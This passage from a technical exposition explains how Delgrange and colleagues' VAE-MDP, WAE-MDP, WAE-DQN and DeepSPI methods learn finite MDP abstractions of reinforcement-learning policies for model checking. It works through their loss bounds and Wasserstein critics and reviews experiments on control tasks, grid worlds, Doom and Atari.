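A collapsed model, which gives every state the same code, also has a transition loss of 0, and its reward loss is 0 too if the reward never changes. The value bound is then 0, and it is correct because the finite MDP predicts exactly how much reward the latent policy will collect. But the latent policy can't react to changes in the state, so it would be useless for balancing a pole. A low transition loss is therefore evidence of a good abstraction only if the latent policy also performs well. For this reason, Delgrange and colleagues chose models by the trade-off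 between the losses and the return, which is the total reward per episode.

Their first remedy changes the objective during training. Instead of $D + R$, they minimize

$$D + \beta R - \alpha H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the codes over all the recorded states. It is 0 if every state has the same code and reaches its maximum if the encoder uses all codes equally often. For 512 codes, this maximum is 6.24 nats.

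For the first 10,000 steps, $\beta$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 10, so the objective encourages the encoder to use many codes but not to make them predictable. After that, $\beta$ rises towards 1 and $\alpha$ falls towards 0. With a typical setting, $\beta$ is 0.63 and $\alpha$ is 3.7 after 100,000 of these steps, and they are 0.99 and 0.07 after 500,000, so training ends with almost the original objective. Without this schedule, the model collapsed to a single state and action after a few training steps.

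The second remedy changes which recorded steps the encoder trains on. A replay buffer holds up to a million steps. In the version for CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, each step has a priority of $N/b$, where $N$ is the number of steps so far and $b$ is the number of times the step's code has occurred. After 10,000 steps, a step whose code has occurred 5,000 times has a priority of 2, and one whose code has occurred 10 times has a priority of 1,000. Sampling in direct proportion to these priorities would distort the data too much, so the method uses roughly their cube roots. It then draws the step with the rarer code about 8 times as often as the other, instead of 500 times. For Pendulum and LunarLander, the method gives priority to steps with a high training loss.

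Delgrange and colleagues compared uniform and prioritized replay on CartPole. When they sampled steps uniformly from the buffer, the encoder ended up using only two codes, while prioritized replay kept many more in use. The encoder copies the two label bits, so it could produce up to four codes even if its learned bits never changed. The two remaining codes may therefore have recorded only a label. In three other comparisons, uniform replay left only one or a few codes in use.

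### The experiments of 2022

The trained policies came from deep Q-networks (DQN) for CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, and from soft actor-critic (SAC) for Pendulum and LunarLander, which have continuous actions. Delgrange and colleagues trained five models per task from different random seeds and tested each latent policy in the original environment, averaging the return over 30 episodes. The latent policies eventually matched the returns of the original policies.

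This is good evidence that short codes can retain what a policy needs in small control tasks. The states in these environments consist of two to eight numbers, so the encoder did not have to compress images or a recurrent vector. Thirty episodes also provide little information about rare failures. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has a 21 per cent chance of completing 30 without a failure.

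Imitation can fail if the latent policy chooses a slightly different action and reaches a state that the original policy never visits. The encoder has no data for that state, and the original policy may perform poorly there too. For Acrobot and Pendulum, Delgrange and colleagues trained the original policy from random starting states so that it could handle a wider range of situations. They also collected data with a mixture of the two policies, following the latent policy half the time at first and less often as training went on. They suggest that a failed imitation can be a useful sign that the original policy is not robust.

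The reward losses were low, but for most models the estimated transition losses lay between 1/5 and 3/5. These are too high for the reachability bound to be informative, which requires a transition loss below 0.11 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Delgrange and colleagues did not expect the transition losses to reach zero, because merging states turns deterministic movement into random transitions, as in the two-cell example.

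A simple calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose a deterministic process spends exactly $m$ steps in each cell before moving to the next. Counting gives a probability of $1/m$ for leaving. The row is wrong by $1/m$ on the $m-1$ steps that stay and by $1 - 1/m$ on the one that leaves, so the transition loss is

$$\frac{2(m-1)}{m^2}.$$

This is 0.50 for two steps per cell, 0.32 for five and 0.18 for ten. Smooth motion that stays in each cell for two to eight steps should therefore give losses of 0.2 to 0.5. Higher losses require further uncertainty, such as several possible next cells.

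The formula also shows that larger cells can lower the transition loss, since a process that stays in a cell for 100 steps has a loss of only 0.02. The finite MDP would predict almost every step correctly but would be wrong about when the process leaves the cell. It gives a 63 per cent chance of leaving within the first 99 steps, although the process never leaves that early.

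## Wasserstein autoencoders that learn a finite MDP

The training objective of the VAE-MDP favours codes that are easy to predict and decode, but it doesn't contain the two losses that appear in the value bounds. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues included such losses in the objective of a new model, the WAE-MDP. This model is a Wasserstein autoencoder, which compares data with a model's output by the Wasserstein distance instead of the KL divergence. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain that the KL divergence compares two distributions point by point and gives poor guidance where they barely overlap, while the Wasserstein distance still shows how far apart they are because it measures how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

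### Matching transitions by optimal transport

A finite MDP with decoders can generate imitation transitions. The model draws a code, an abstract action and a next code under the latent policy, and the decoders turn them into a state, an action and a next state. The finite MDP's reward function supplies the reward. The training objective is to bring the distribution of these imitations close to that of the transitions recorded under the original policy. The distance between two transitions is the sum of the distances between their states, actions, rewards and next states.

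Computing this Wasserstein distance directly would mean finding the pairing of recorded and generated transitions with the smallest average distance. A theorem about Wasserstein autoencoders simplifies this search to pairing each recorded transition with the decoding of its own code, as long as the encoder uses every code exactly as often as the model generates it.

Suppose the data are the positions 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and two codes decode to 0.15 and 0.85. If the model generates each code half the time, the encoder can assign every position to the nearer code, at an average distance of 0.05. If the model generates the first code three quarters of the time, the encoder must also assign 0.8 to that code, and the average distance rises to 0.2.

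An encoder network can't satisfy the condition on frequencies exactly, so training adds a penalty for violating it.

### The objective term by term

The penalty involves three distributions over a code, an abstract action and a next code.

| Distribution | Code and abstract action | Next code |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | encoded from a recorded step | encoded from the recorded next state |
| $\mathcal T$ | encoded from a recorded step | drawn from the finite MDP |
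| $\bar\xi$ | drawn from the finite MDP under the latent policy | drawn from the finite MDP |

The theorem requires $Q$ and $\bar\xi$ to match. By the triangle inequality, $W(Q, \bar\xi) \le W(Q, \mathcal T) + W(\mathcal T, \bar\xi)$, and Delgrange and colleagues prove that $W(Q, \mathcal T)$ is at most the transition loss. Their objective is therefore to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(s, g(c)) + d(a, \psi(c,b)) + d(s', g(c'))\big] + L_R^{\pi} + \beta\,\big(W(\mathcal T, \bar\xi) + L_P^{\pi}\big).$$

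The superscript $\pi$ marks averages over the steps of the original policy.

- The expectation is the reconstruction error. It measures how far the decoded state $g(c)$, action $\psi(c,b)$ and next state $g(c')$ lie from the recorded ones.
- $L_R^{\pi}$ is the reward loss, the average absolute difference between the recorded reward and $\bar R(c,b)$.
- $L_P^{\pi}$ is the transition regularizer, the average Wasserstein distance between the true distribution over next codes and the finite MDP's row $\bar P(\cdot \mid c,b)$.
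- $W(\mathcal T, \bar\xi)$ is the steady-state regularizer. It compares the codes and actions that occur under the original policy with those that the finite MDP generates under the latent policy.

In the experiments, the two regularizers have separate weights between 10 and 100.

Replacing $W(Q, \mathcal T)$ with $L_P^{\pi}$ makes the objective usefully stricter. If the two drone positions near the post, which the policy visits equally often, share a code, then a crash follows that code half the time in both the data and the finite MDP, so $Q$ and $\mathcal T$ agree. But $L_P^{\pi}$ compares the finite MDP's row with the transitions from each position separately, giving an error of 0.5 for both.

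### Why the steady-state term is needed

The value bounds hold for the latent policy, while the training data come from the original policy. Of the four terms, only the steady-state regularizer contains the latent policy, so without it, training would never adjust that policy.

In an example with a single cell, the original policy goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. If the latent policy chooses each direction half the time and the two actions are a distance of 1 apart, the steady-state term is 0.3. It falls to zero when the latent policy also goes left 80 per cent of the time. With many cells, the term also measures differences in how often each cell occurs.

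Matching frequencies still doesn't guarantee that the latent policy behaves like the original one. In the earlier corridor example, the original policy remembers which door is safe, but the code doesn't record it. If each door is safe half the time, a latent policy that picks a door at random matches the recorded frequencies. The transition loss, reward loss and steady-state term can then all be zero.

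But in the environment, this latent policy opens the wrong door half the time. The reconstruction error is the only term in the objective that penalizes the merge, because a single decoded state can't match both memories.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that this gap closes if the latent policy generates the training steps. The losses in the objective then equal the losses in the bounds, $L_R^{\bar\pi}$ and $L_P^{\bar\pi}$. In their final settings, they mixed steps chosen by the latent policy into the training data for only one of their five tasks, Pendulum.

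### How training estimates the distances

Neither of the two Wasserstein distances has a convenient formula for training, so two more networks, called critics, estimate them. By the duality theorem, the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under them, over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training moves each critic towards the function that gives the largest difference. For example, suppose that a code has one bit, and the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 in the data and 0.6 in the finite MDP. The function $f(x) = x$ gives the largest difference, with averages of 0.9 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.3.

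Each training step proceeds as follows.

1. Draw 128 recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$ from the replay buffer.
2. Encode each one as $(c,b,c')$.
3. Draw another next code $c^*$ from the finite MDP's row for $(c,b)$.
4. Generate a transition $(z,b',z')$ from the finite MDP under the latent policy.
5. Update the two critics to increase the differences
$$f_1(c,b,c^*) - f_1(z,b',z') \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(s,a,c,b,c') - f_2(s,a,c,b,c^*),$$
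averaged over the 128 steps, minus a penalty on their gradients.
6. On every $m$-th step, update the encoder, the decoders, the finite MDP and the latent policy to reduce the reconstruction error, the reward loss and the weighted differences.

In the experiments, $m$ is between 5 and 20, which gives the critics time to adapt before the model changes again.

The first critic estimates the steady-state term, and the second estimates the transition loss. The second critic also receives the original state and action. If it received only codes, it could compare only averages over a cell, and the loss for the merged drone positions would appear to be zero. With the original state as an input, it can score "crash" highly for one position and "safe" highly for the other, which reveals the error of 0.5. Its Lipschitz limit applies only to the next code, so its output can change sharply between two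 nearby drone positions.

To enforce the limit, the method uses the fact that a differentiable function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 exactly when its gradient is never longer than 1. It can't check the gradient everywhere. Instead, it picks a random point on the straight line between the two inputs being compared and adds the penalty

$$\delta\,\big(\lVert \nabla f \rVert - 1\big)^2,$$

with $\delta$ equal to 10 or 20. This penalizes gradients that are too short as well as those that are too long.

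The recorded steps should come from the original policy's stationary distribution. Delgrange and colleagues add a reset state to each environment. The process enters this state when an episode ends and leaves it with probability 1/4 at each step. The random wait prevents fixed cycles, which would violate their ergodicity assumption.

A separate component supplies the starting code $z$ in step 4. The model doesn't compute the finite MDP's stationary distribution from its table. The component would have to match that distribution if both regularizers reached zero, but it may differ until then.

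### A deterministic encoder with a smoothed step

The encoder network outputs a real number $x$ for each learned bit, and the finished encoder returns 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Because this step function gives no useful gradient, training replaces it with the smooth curve

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x/\lambda}},$$

which approaches the step as the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero. Unlike the VAE-MDP's encoder, this one adds no noise, so a state always has the same code. As before, the method copies the labels into reserved bits.

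At a temperature of 2/3, which Delgrange and colleagues found best in general, an output of $x = 1$ becomes 0.95 and $x = 0.1$ becomes 0.57. Both round to 1. They keep the temperatures fixed throughout training, so the other networks train on soft values such as 0.57 and receive exact bits only at the end. The rounding may therefore change how the decoders and the latent policy behave.

Rounding turns the trained networks into a finite MDP. Each state gets one binary code, the transition network gives the probabilities of the possible next codes, and the reward network gives one reward for each code and abstract action. Unlike the VAE-MDP, this method does not require rebuilding the transition table by counting afterwards.

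The bounds use the total variation distance between rows, while the critics use the Euclidean distance between codes. This causes no problem for exact bits, because two different codes are at least 1 apart, so the Euclidean version of the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the total variation distance. The argument fails for soft bits, because values such as 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.02 apart during training but round to 0 and 1.

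Delgrange and colleagues address this with a second distance, $d/(\lambda + d)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance and $\lambda$ is the temperature. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this distance approaches 1 for different codes and stays at 0 for equal ones. They prove that the weighted Euclidean term bounds the corresponding term in the second distance if the regularizer weight is at least $1/\lambda$. Their weights meet this condition at the temperatures they used. But at a temperature of 2/3, the second distance between 0.49 and 0.51 is only 0.03, and the required weight grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small loss before rounding stays small afterwards.

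### Predicting the bits one after another

The VAE-MDP's transition network predicted each bit of the next code independently. An example from the 2023 paper shows the problem with this, using a Markov chain with four states and three-bit codes. The first bit is the label "goal" and the second is the label "unsafe". From the initial state, 000, the chain moves to the goal, 100, with probability 1/2, and to each of two unsafe states, 010 and 011, with probability 1/4.

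The first two bits of the next code are therefore each 1 with probability 1/2, and the third is 1 with probability 1/4. A model with independent bits can match these three probabilities exactly, but it then multiplies the bits' probabilities as if the bits were unrelated.

| Next code | Meaning | True probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | initial state | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100 | goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
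| 010 | unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 110 | no such state | 0 | 3/16 |
| 001, 101, 111 | no such states | 0 | 1/16 each |

The last two rows add up to 3/8, so more than a third of the probability goes to codes that don't represent any state. Two of these codes, 110 and 111, are labeled both "goal" and "unsafe" and have a total probability of 1/4. The total variation distance from the true row is 9/16. More data or longer training can't reduce the error much, because a product of three separate probabilities can't represent the true row.

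The WAE-MDP instead predicts each bit from the bits before it:

$$\bar P(c' \mid c,b) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bar P(c'_i \mid c'_1, \dots, c'_{i-1}, c, b).$$

In the example, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the other two bits are always 0, which gives 100. If it is 0, the second bit is always 1 and the third is 1 with probability 1/2, which gives 010 and 011 with probability 1/4 each. These are the true probabilities, and every other code has probability 0.

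Any distribution over binary codes has such a factorization. A single network computes all the factors, with some connections masked so that the prediction for a bit can't depend on that bit or on later ones. The sigmoid at the network's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so even impossible codes get a very small positive probability.

### Comparison with the VAE-MDP

Delgrange and colleagues tested both methods on the five control tasks from their earlier work. To make model checking easier, they reduced LunarLander's codes from 16 bits to 14 and its abstract actions from five to three for both methods.

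The WAE-MDP distilled policies up to 10 times faster than the VAE-MDP. Its latent policies matched the original policies' returns early in training on all five tasks, while the VAE-MDP sometimes needed its whole training budget. Some latent policies outperformed the originals. The paper attributes this to a latent policy having to choose its action in the same way for all states in a cell, which can remove erratic differences in behavior between similar states.

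The WAE-MDP's estimated losses also settled quickly and, where the two methods had comparable returns, were close to the VAE-MDP's or lower. Its learned transition probabilities soon gave losses similar to those from a table of counted transitions. The VAE-MDP converged slowly and unstably, and its counted table gave lower losses than its learned probabilities, as the independence problem would suggest. The five WAE-MDP models chosen for verification still had estimated transition losses between 0.13 and 0.65, all too high for an informative reachability bound at $\gamma = 0.9$.

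The encoder did not collapse to a single code, and the method needed no entropy bonus, training schedule or prioritized replay. One reason is that its regularizers compare code frequencies over all states, rather than requiring the encoder's distribution for each state to match the model's prediction. Another is that the component that supplies $z$ draws each learned bit independently, with equal probability of 0 and 1. In CartPole, one bit marks the reset state and six are learned, so an encoder that gave all states the same six bits would match only 1/64 of the generated codes. The steady-state term would then be at least 63/64, or about 74 after multiplying by its weight of 75.

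The fair coins encourage the encoder to divide frequently visited regions into many codes and rare ones into few. They can also prevent the steady-state term from reaching zero. If only one state has a certain label, a deterministic encoder gives that state a single code, while the model spreads the label over all combinations of the learned bits.

The VAE-MDP's remedies against collapse account for much of the difference in speed. On CartPole, they first made its encoder choose codes completely at random, so the codes contained no information about the state apart from the labels. Useful learning began only after about 400,000 steps, whereas the WAE-MDP that Delgrange and colleagues selected for CartPole had trained for 120,000 steps in total.

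The comparison is in training steps, and each WAE-MDP step includes training two critics, so the saving in computing time may be different. The two methods also differ in their loss, encoder, transition network and treatment of code frequencies, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Some of the improvement may come from predicting bits in sequence, which a variational autoencoder could also do.

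The new method also has settings to tune. Delgrange and colleagues searched over learning rates, network sizes, temperatures, regularizer weights and the number of critic updates, and chose different values for each task. The regularizer weights and temperatures affected the latent policy's performance most. The researchers warn that images may need a different distance, so that reconstructing states doesn't outweigh reconstructing actions and rewards.

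They also report that policies highly sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to distill. A coarse code can plausibly make this worse. If a small change in a joint's angle requires a different torque, a latent policy that treats all angles in a cell alike will often apply the wrong one.

### Errors in the estimated distances

The critics' estimates can be too low or too high. In the one-bit example, where the true distance is 0.3, an undertrained critic with a slope of 0.5 returns 0.15. A fully trained critic overestimates the distance, because the gradient penalty only discourages slopes above 1. Suppose that the critic is a straight line with slope $k$, the true distance is $W$ and the regularizer's weight is $\beta$. The critic then maximizes $\beta k W - \delta (k-1)^2$, which gives

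$$k = 1 + \frac{\beta W}{2\delta}, \qquad \text{estimate} = W + \frac{\beta W^2}{2\delta}.$$

With the published settings for the transition loss, the estimate is 0.32 for CartPole and Acrobot and 0.41 for the other three tasks. These overestimates don't distort training much, because the estimate still rises with the true distance and is zero only when that distance is zero. But they mean that the value of the training loss is not a Wasserstein distance.

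Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), where such critics originated, supports this caution. According to *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), a critic trained with the form of penalty used in the WAE-MDP does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance, partly because the points at which the penalty checks the gradient don't come from the optimal pairing of samples. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021) proves that penalizing only gradient norms above 1 leads to a different quantity, which gives more weight to moving probability along busy routes. The extra term with $W^2$ above has a similar effect.

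Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) go further in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, arguing that the training loss of these networks is not a meaningful approximation of the distance. They also point out that the theory assumes the best possible critic after every model update, which doesn't happen in practice. Their evidence comes mostly from image generation. The distance between distributions over short binary codes should be easier to estimate, but the WAE-MDP also updates its critics only a few times between model updates.

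The data usually contain only one next state for each exact state and action, so a sufficiently flexible critic for the transition loss could memorize which next code followed each recorded state. It would then return the inflated estimate $\hat L_P$ instead of the true loss. A critic that varies smoothly between states avoids some of this inflation, but it may miss the difference between two nearby drone positions.

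None of these errors affects the final certificate, because measuring $\hat L_P$ on new steps of the latent policy doesn't require a critic. This measurement also includes the effects of rounding and of switching from the original policy to the latent one. In the corridor example, the measured loss would be large once the latent policy started opening the wrong door. Training can't guarantee that the measured losses will be low, even when both regularizers appear close to zero.

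### Methods since 2023

Later work has mostly reused the losses for training agents. Delgrange and colleagues adapted the WAE-MDP to learn alongside the policy in their framework for moving between rooms. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps the reward and transition losses but limits how far the policy may change in each update, and tests its agent on Atari games. Delgrange also led the original WAE-MDP work, so these projects are not independent tests of the method.

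*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) instead estimates the finite MDP's transition probabilities and costs from a single trajectory, generated by an exploration policy that picks actions at random regardless of the state. It then solves the finite MDP for an optimal policy. Random actions avoid the bias of the earlier car example, in which the sampling policy accelerated only far from the obstacle and braked only close to it. But they may rarely lead to the states that a trained policy visits, such as those in which a pole has stayed upright for several minutes.

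## Learning the policy and the finite MDP together

The VAE-MDP and the WAE-MDP both start from a trained policy and produce a latent policy that imitates it. The model checker's result then applies to the copy, which may perform worse than the original. In the earlier car example, one cell contains positions far from an obstacle (90 per cent of visits) and close to it (10 per cent). The original policy accelerates when far and brakes when close, which gives an average collision risk of 0.029. A latent policy has the same action probabilities throughout the cell. If it copies the original's action frequencies, it accelerates 90 per cent of the time even when the car is close to the obstacle, and the risk rises to 0.091. If the only goal is to avoid collisions, a policy trained on the abstract states from the start could learn to brake throughout the cell, which would reduce the risk to 0.02.

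### Deep Q-learning on abstract states

In their work on moving between rooms, Delgrange and colleagues train the latent policy directly and learn the finite MDP at the same time. Their method, WAE-DQN, combines the WAE-MDP with a deep Q-network, which estimates $Q(c,a)$, the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in abstract state $c$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

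Delgrange and colleagues give the training loop in the 2024 version of the paper:

1. Encode the current state and take the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one. Store the step in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps, and update the encoder and the finite MDP to reduce the WAE-MDP's training loss for the current latent policy.
3. Draw another batch, and update the encoder and the Q-network to reduce the average of
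$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(\hat\phi(s'), a') - Q(\phi(s), a)\Big)^2.$$

The hats mark copies of the networks whose weights slowly follow those of the originals. Ordinary deep Q-learning keeps such a copy of the Q-network so that the training target changes slowly. WAE-DQN also needs a copy of the encoder, because the target would otherwise jump whenever the encoder gave $s'$ a new code.

Step 3 trains the encoder to separate states that call for different actions. If the close and far positions of the car share a code, they get the same Q-value, and the squared error can't reach zero. Distillation lacks this signal because the original policy is already trained when the encoder starts learning.

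Even after joint training, the engineer still has to estimate the finished latent policy's transition loss on new steps.

### Rooms and a planner

Delgrange and colleagues apply the method to tasks that are too long for ordinary reinforcement learning, such as delivering a package across a warehouse. The engineer supplies a map in the form of a graph whose vertices are rooms. Each room is an MDP that the engineer can simulate but whose dynamics are unknown. For every exit direction, WAE-DQN trains a latent policy to leave through that exit while avoiding bad states. A planner then chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room.

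The planner has to remember which room the agent came from. Suppose a room has north and east exits that both lead towards the goal, and a hazard lies between the west door and the east exit. An agent that enters from the west should leave by the north exit, while one that enters from the south can safely leave by the east. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, once the room policies are fixed, a planner that remembers only the previous room can be optimal.

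They compute the planner on a small MDP whose states are pairs of a previous and a current room, and whose actions are exits. A move succeeds with probability equal to the discounted reachability value of the room's policy, computed in the room's finite MDP, and otherwise leads to a failure state. The size of the planner's MDP depends only on the map, not on how large the rooms are.

Discounted values can be used as probabilities because discounts multiply. If the agent leaves one room after $i$ steps and the next after $j$, the product $\gamma^i \gamma^j$ is the discount for the whole route. For example, if each room's policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 20 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, then each room has a value of 0.736, and a route through five rooms has a value of $0.736^5 = 0.216$. The undiscounted probability of completing the route is $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

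The planner therefore maximizes a combination of speed and safety. A route that succeeds with probability 0.6 after 50 steps has a value of 0.363, while one that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 100 steps has a value of 0.329. The planner picks the faster route, although it fails four times as often.

### From one room to the whole task

For a single room, the gap between the true and predicted values at the entrance is at most $L_P/(\xi_{\text{reset}}(1-\gamma))$, as in the earlier section on sampling. The proof uses the reset state, from which the process always moves to an entrance. The gap at the reset state is $\gamma$ times the gap at the entrance, and it is at most the average gap divided by $\xi_{\text{reset}}$. The average gap is at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, so cancelling $\gamma$ gives the bound. The 2025 version also restores a factor missing from the sample-size formula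 in the 2024 theorem.

These room bounds may not hold in the full task. For example, the agent might enter a room through each of four doors equally often during training, while the planner always sends it through the south door. If the finite MDP is wrong only on the path from that door, the transition loss in the full task can be about four times the loss in training.

Delgrange and colleagues handle this shift with two additions. The first is a learned entrance function, which predicts the abstract state in which the agent enters a room from a given direction. Its average error in total variation is the entrance loss $L_I$. The second is a constant $K$ that allows for the difference between the states visited in training and in the full task. The gap at the start of the task is then at most

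$$\frac{L_I + K\, \mathbb{E}[L_P^{\text{room}}]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}(1-\gamma)},$$

where the expectation averages the rooms' training losses over the rooms and directions that occur under the planner, and $\xi_{\text{reset}}$ now refers to the whole task. The theorem requires the training episodes to cover every state that the agent can visit in the full task.

The bound shows that the predicted value approaches the true one if all the losses approach zero. It is of little use for estimating the size of the error, because $K$ can be enormous. In the 2024 version, Delgrange and colleagues give an explicit formula for the case in which the training and actual entrance states are the same. The formula contains the largest ratio between the states' training and actual probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.01 and 1,000 states, this factor is about 21,000.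 The positions of an agent and one adversary in a 20-by-20 room already make 160,000 states.

### Grid world and Doom

The first case study is a grid world of nine rooms, each with 20 by 20 cells, in which 11 adversaries patrol, chase the agent or move at random. The second is a map of eight rooms in the video game Doom, where the agent sees images and can shoot. Its adversaries pursue the agent, and more appear about every 60 steps. In each environment, Delgrange and colleagues trained only four latent policies, one per direction, and used them in every room. They then added rooms and adversaries to the grid, and adversaries to the Doom map, without retraining the policies.

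The table gives the results for $\gamma = 0.99$, with observed figures averaged over 30 runs. The success rate is the undiscounted share of runs that reached the goal.

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
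| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions are within 0.02 of the observed values, even with more than twice the original number of adversaries. This is the paper's best evidence that a finite MDP learned from images can predict how well a controller will perform.

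The grid results are much worse. For nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value is 43 times the observed one. The prediction corresponds to certain success after 83 steps, whereas the observed figures imply that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. Delgrange and colleagues call the predictions consistent with the observations because each prediction lies between the observed discounted value and the success rate. In this case that range runs from 0.010 to 0.70, so almost any prediction would fall within it.

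The extra lives may explain part of the difference. A time-out costs a life but doesn't end the run if the agent has another, so a run can succeed after long delays. The room policies were trained with a single life. The theory also assumes that the situation at the entrance of a room depends only on the direction of entry, but in the grid world, lost lives and the adversaries' movements carry over from one room to the next.

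The transition losses are too high for the bound to explain why the predictions work in Doom. They range from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom and from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even a loss of 0.32 gives a bound of 32 on the average gap, which is uninformative. Delgrange and colleagues point out that Doom, which has the lower losses, also has the better predictions. This is encouraging, but it compares only two environments.

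Delgrange and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on the whole nine-room grid as a baseline, with several standard improvements and extra rewards for moving closer to the goal. It had three lives, compared with one for the room policies, and a time limit five times longer. It learned to avoid adversaries better but did not learn to reach the goal. This shows the benefit of dividing the task with a known map, which the baseline did not have. The comparison doesn't test whether joint training gives better policies than distillation in the same room.

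### Limiting how fast the policy changes

When an agent learns the policy and the model together, every policy update changes which states it visits, so losses measured before the update may be of little use for judging the new policy. Distillation avoids this problem. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues describe two ways the problem can make an update harmful.

In one, the model wrongly predicts high rewards in a region that the current policy rarely enters, like the warehouse shortcut. A policy optimized in the model will then go straight to that region.

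The encoder can merge two states that are equivalent only under the current policy. Suppose 99 per cent of the agent's visits are to the first state and 1 per cent are to the second. A risky action gives a reward of 2 in the first and −200 in the second, and the current policy tries it once in 1,000 visits. The agent therefore receives the −200 reward only once in 100,000 visits, and the risky action looks better in its data. If it switches to that action in both states, its average reward is $0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 200 = -0.02$.

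The remedy is to limit how much more likely any action may become in one update. Let $D$ be the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its old probability in any state. The earlier derivation of the average bound still works with one change: an average over the new policy's actions is at most $D$ times the average over the old policy's actions. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between the new policy's true and predicted values, over the states that the old policy visits, then

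$$\Delta \le D\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P) + \gamma D \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1/D - \gamma}.$$

The bound applies to the new policy, although the losses are computed only from the old policy's data. It requires $D < 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the losses are multiplied by 10 if the policy doesn't change, by 19 if $D = 1.05$ and by 110 if $D = 1.10$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition on $D$ lets an action's probability rise by only about 1 per cent of its current value per update.

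Rare actions therefore become common slowly. At $D = 1.05$, an action with probability 0.001 needs 128 updates to reach one half. The agent collects new data after each update, so the model's errors about that action's consequences gain weight in the losses before the policy depends on the action.

### Results proved and tested in Deep SPI

The initials stand for safe policy improvement, a guarantee that a new policy is not much worse than the old one. For a fixed encoder, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the model minus

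$$N\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $N$ is the average episode length. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $D = 1.05$, $N = 100$, $K_V = 1$ and no reward loss, this error term falls below 1 only if the transition loss is below 0.00034. For finite models, their constants give $K_V = 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which includes the factor of two that the 2021 formula lacked.

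Another theorem bounds how much the values of two states with the same code can differ. If the average gap is at most $\Delta$, then at most a fraction $2\Delta/\varepsilon$ of the states can have a gap above $\varepsilon/2$. Two states drawn from the old policy's stationary distribution therefore both have gaps of at most $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at least $1 - 4\Delta/\varepsilon$. If they also share a code, their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike the earlier bound for a given pair, this one doesn't divide by the probability of a single state, so it also applies in continuous environments.

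The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set range. DeepSPI subtracts the model losses from PPO's measure of how good an action was, so the same limit applies to the losses. If they were added as separate terms, their changes to the encoder could change the policy's actions without any limit. The theorems don't cover updates where the ratio of new to old action probabilities exceeds $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. PPO only discourages large changes, and a common setting allows ratios up to 1.1.

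Delgrange and colleagues first tested DeepSPI in a small maze with two branches that end in similar-looking cells. A risky action pays off in only one of these cells. PPO merged the two cells and earned about 4.8 per episode, while DeepSPI kept them apart and earned about 8. On 57 Atari games with randomly repeated actions, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and PPO with the DeepMDP losses added separately. It also had lower transition losses.

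The latent states in these experiments were the real-valued outputs of an image network, and the model predicted the next state with a mixture of five Gaussians, so the experiments did not produce finite MDPs. The theory includes finite latent states as a special case, but a model checker could not have used any of the trained models directly.

The paper also tests DreamSPI, a variant in which the policy learns from the model's predictions alone. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score stayed below those of the baselines. Accurate one-step predictions are evidently not yet enough for good planning in this setting.

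### States that summarize a history

The Doom agent receives a single image and its speed, angle and health, so it can't see an adversary behind it. The theory still applies if we treat the complete game state as the original state, because an encoder may ignore part of its input. But the hidden adversary affects what happens next, so ignoring it increases the transition loss.

An agent with incomplete observations can do better by keeping a belief, which is a probability for every possible state given everything it has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ to

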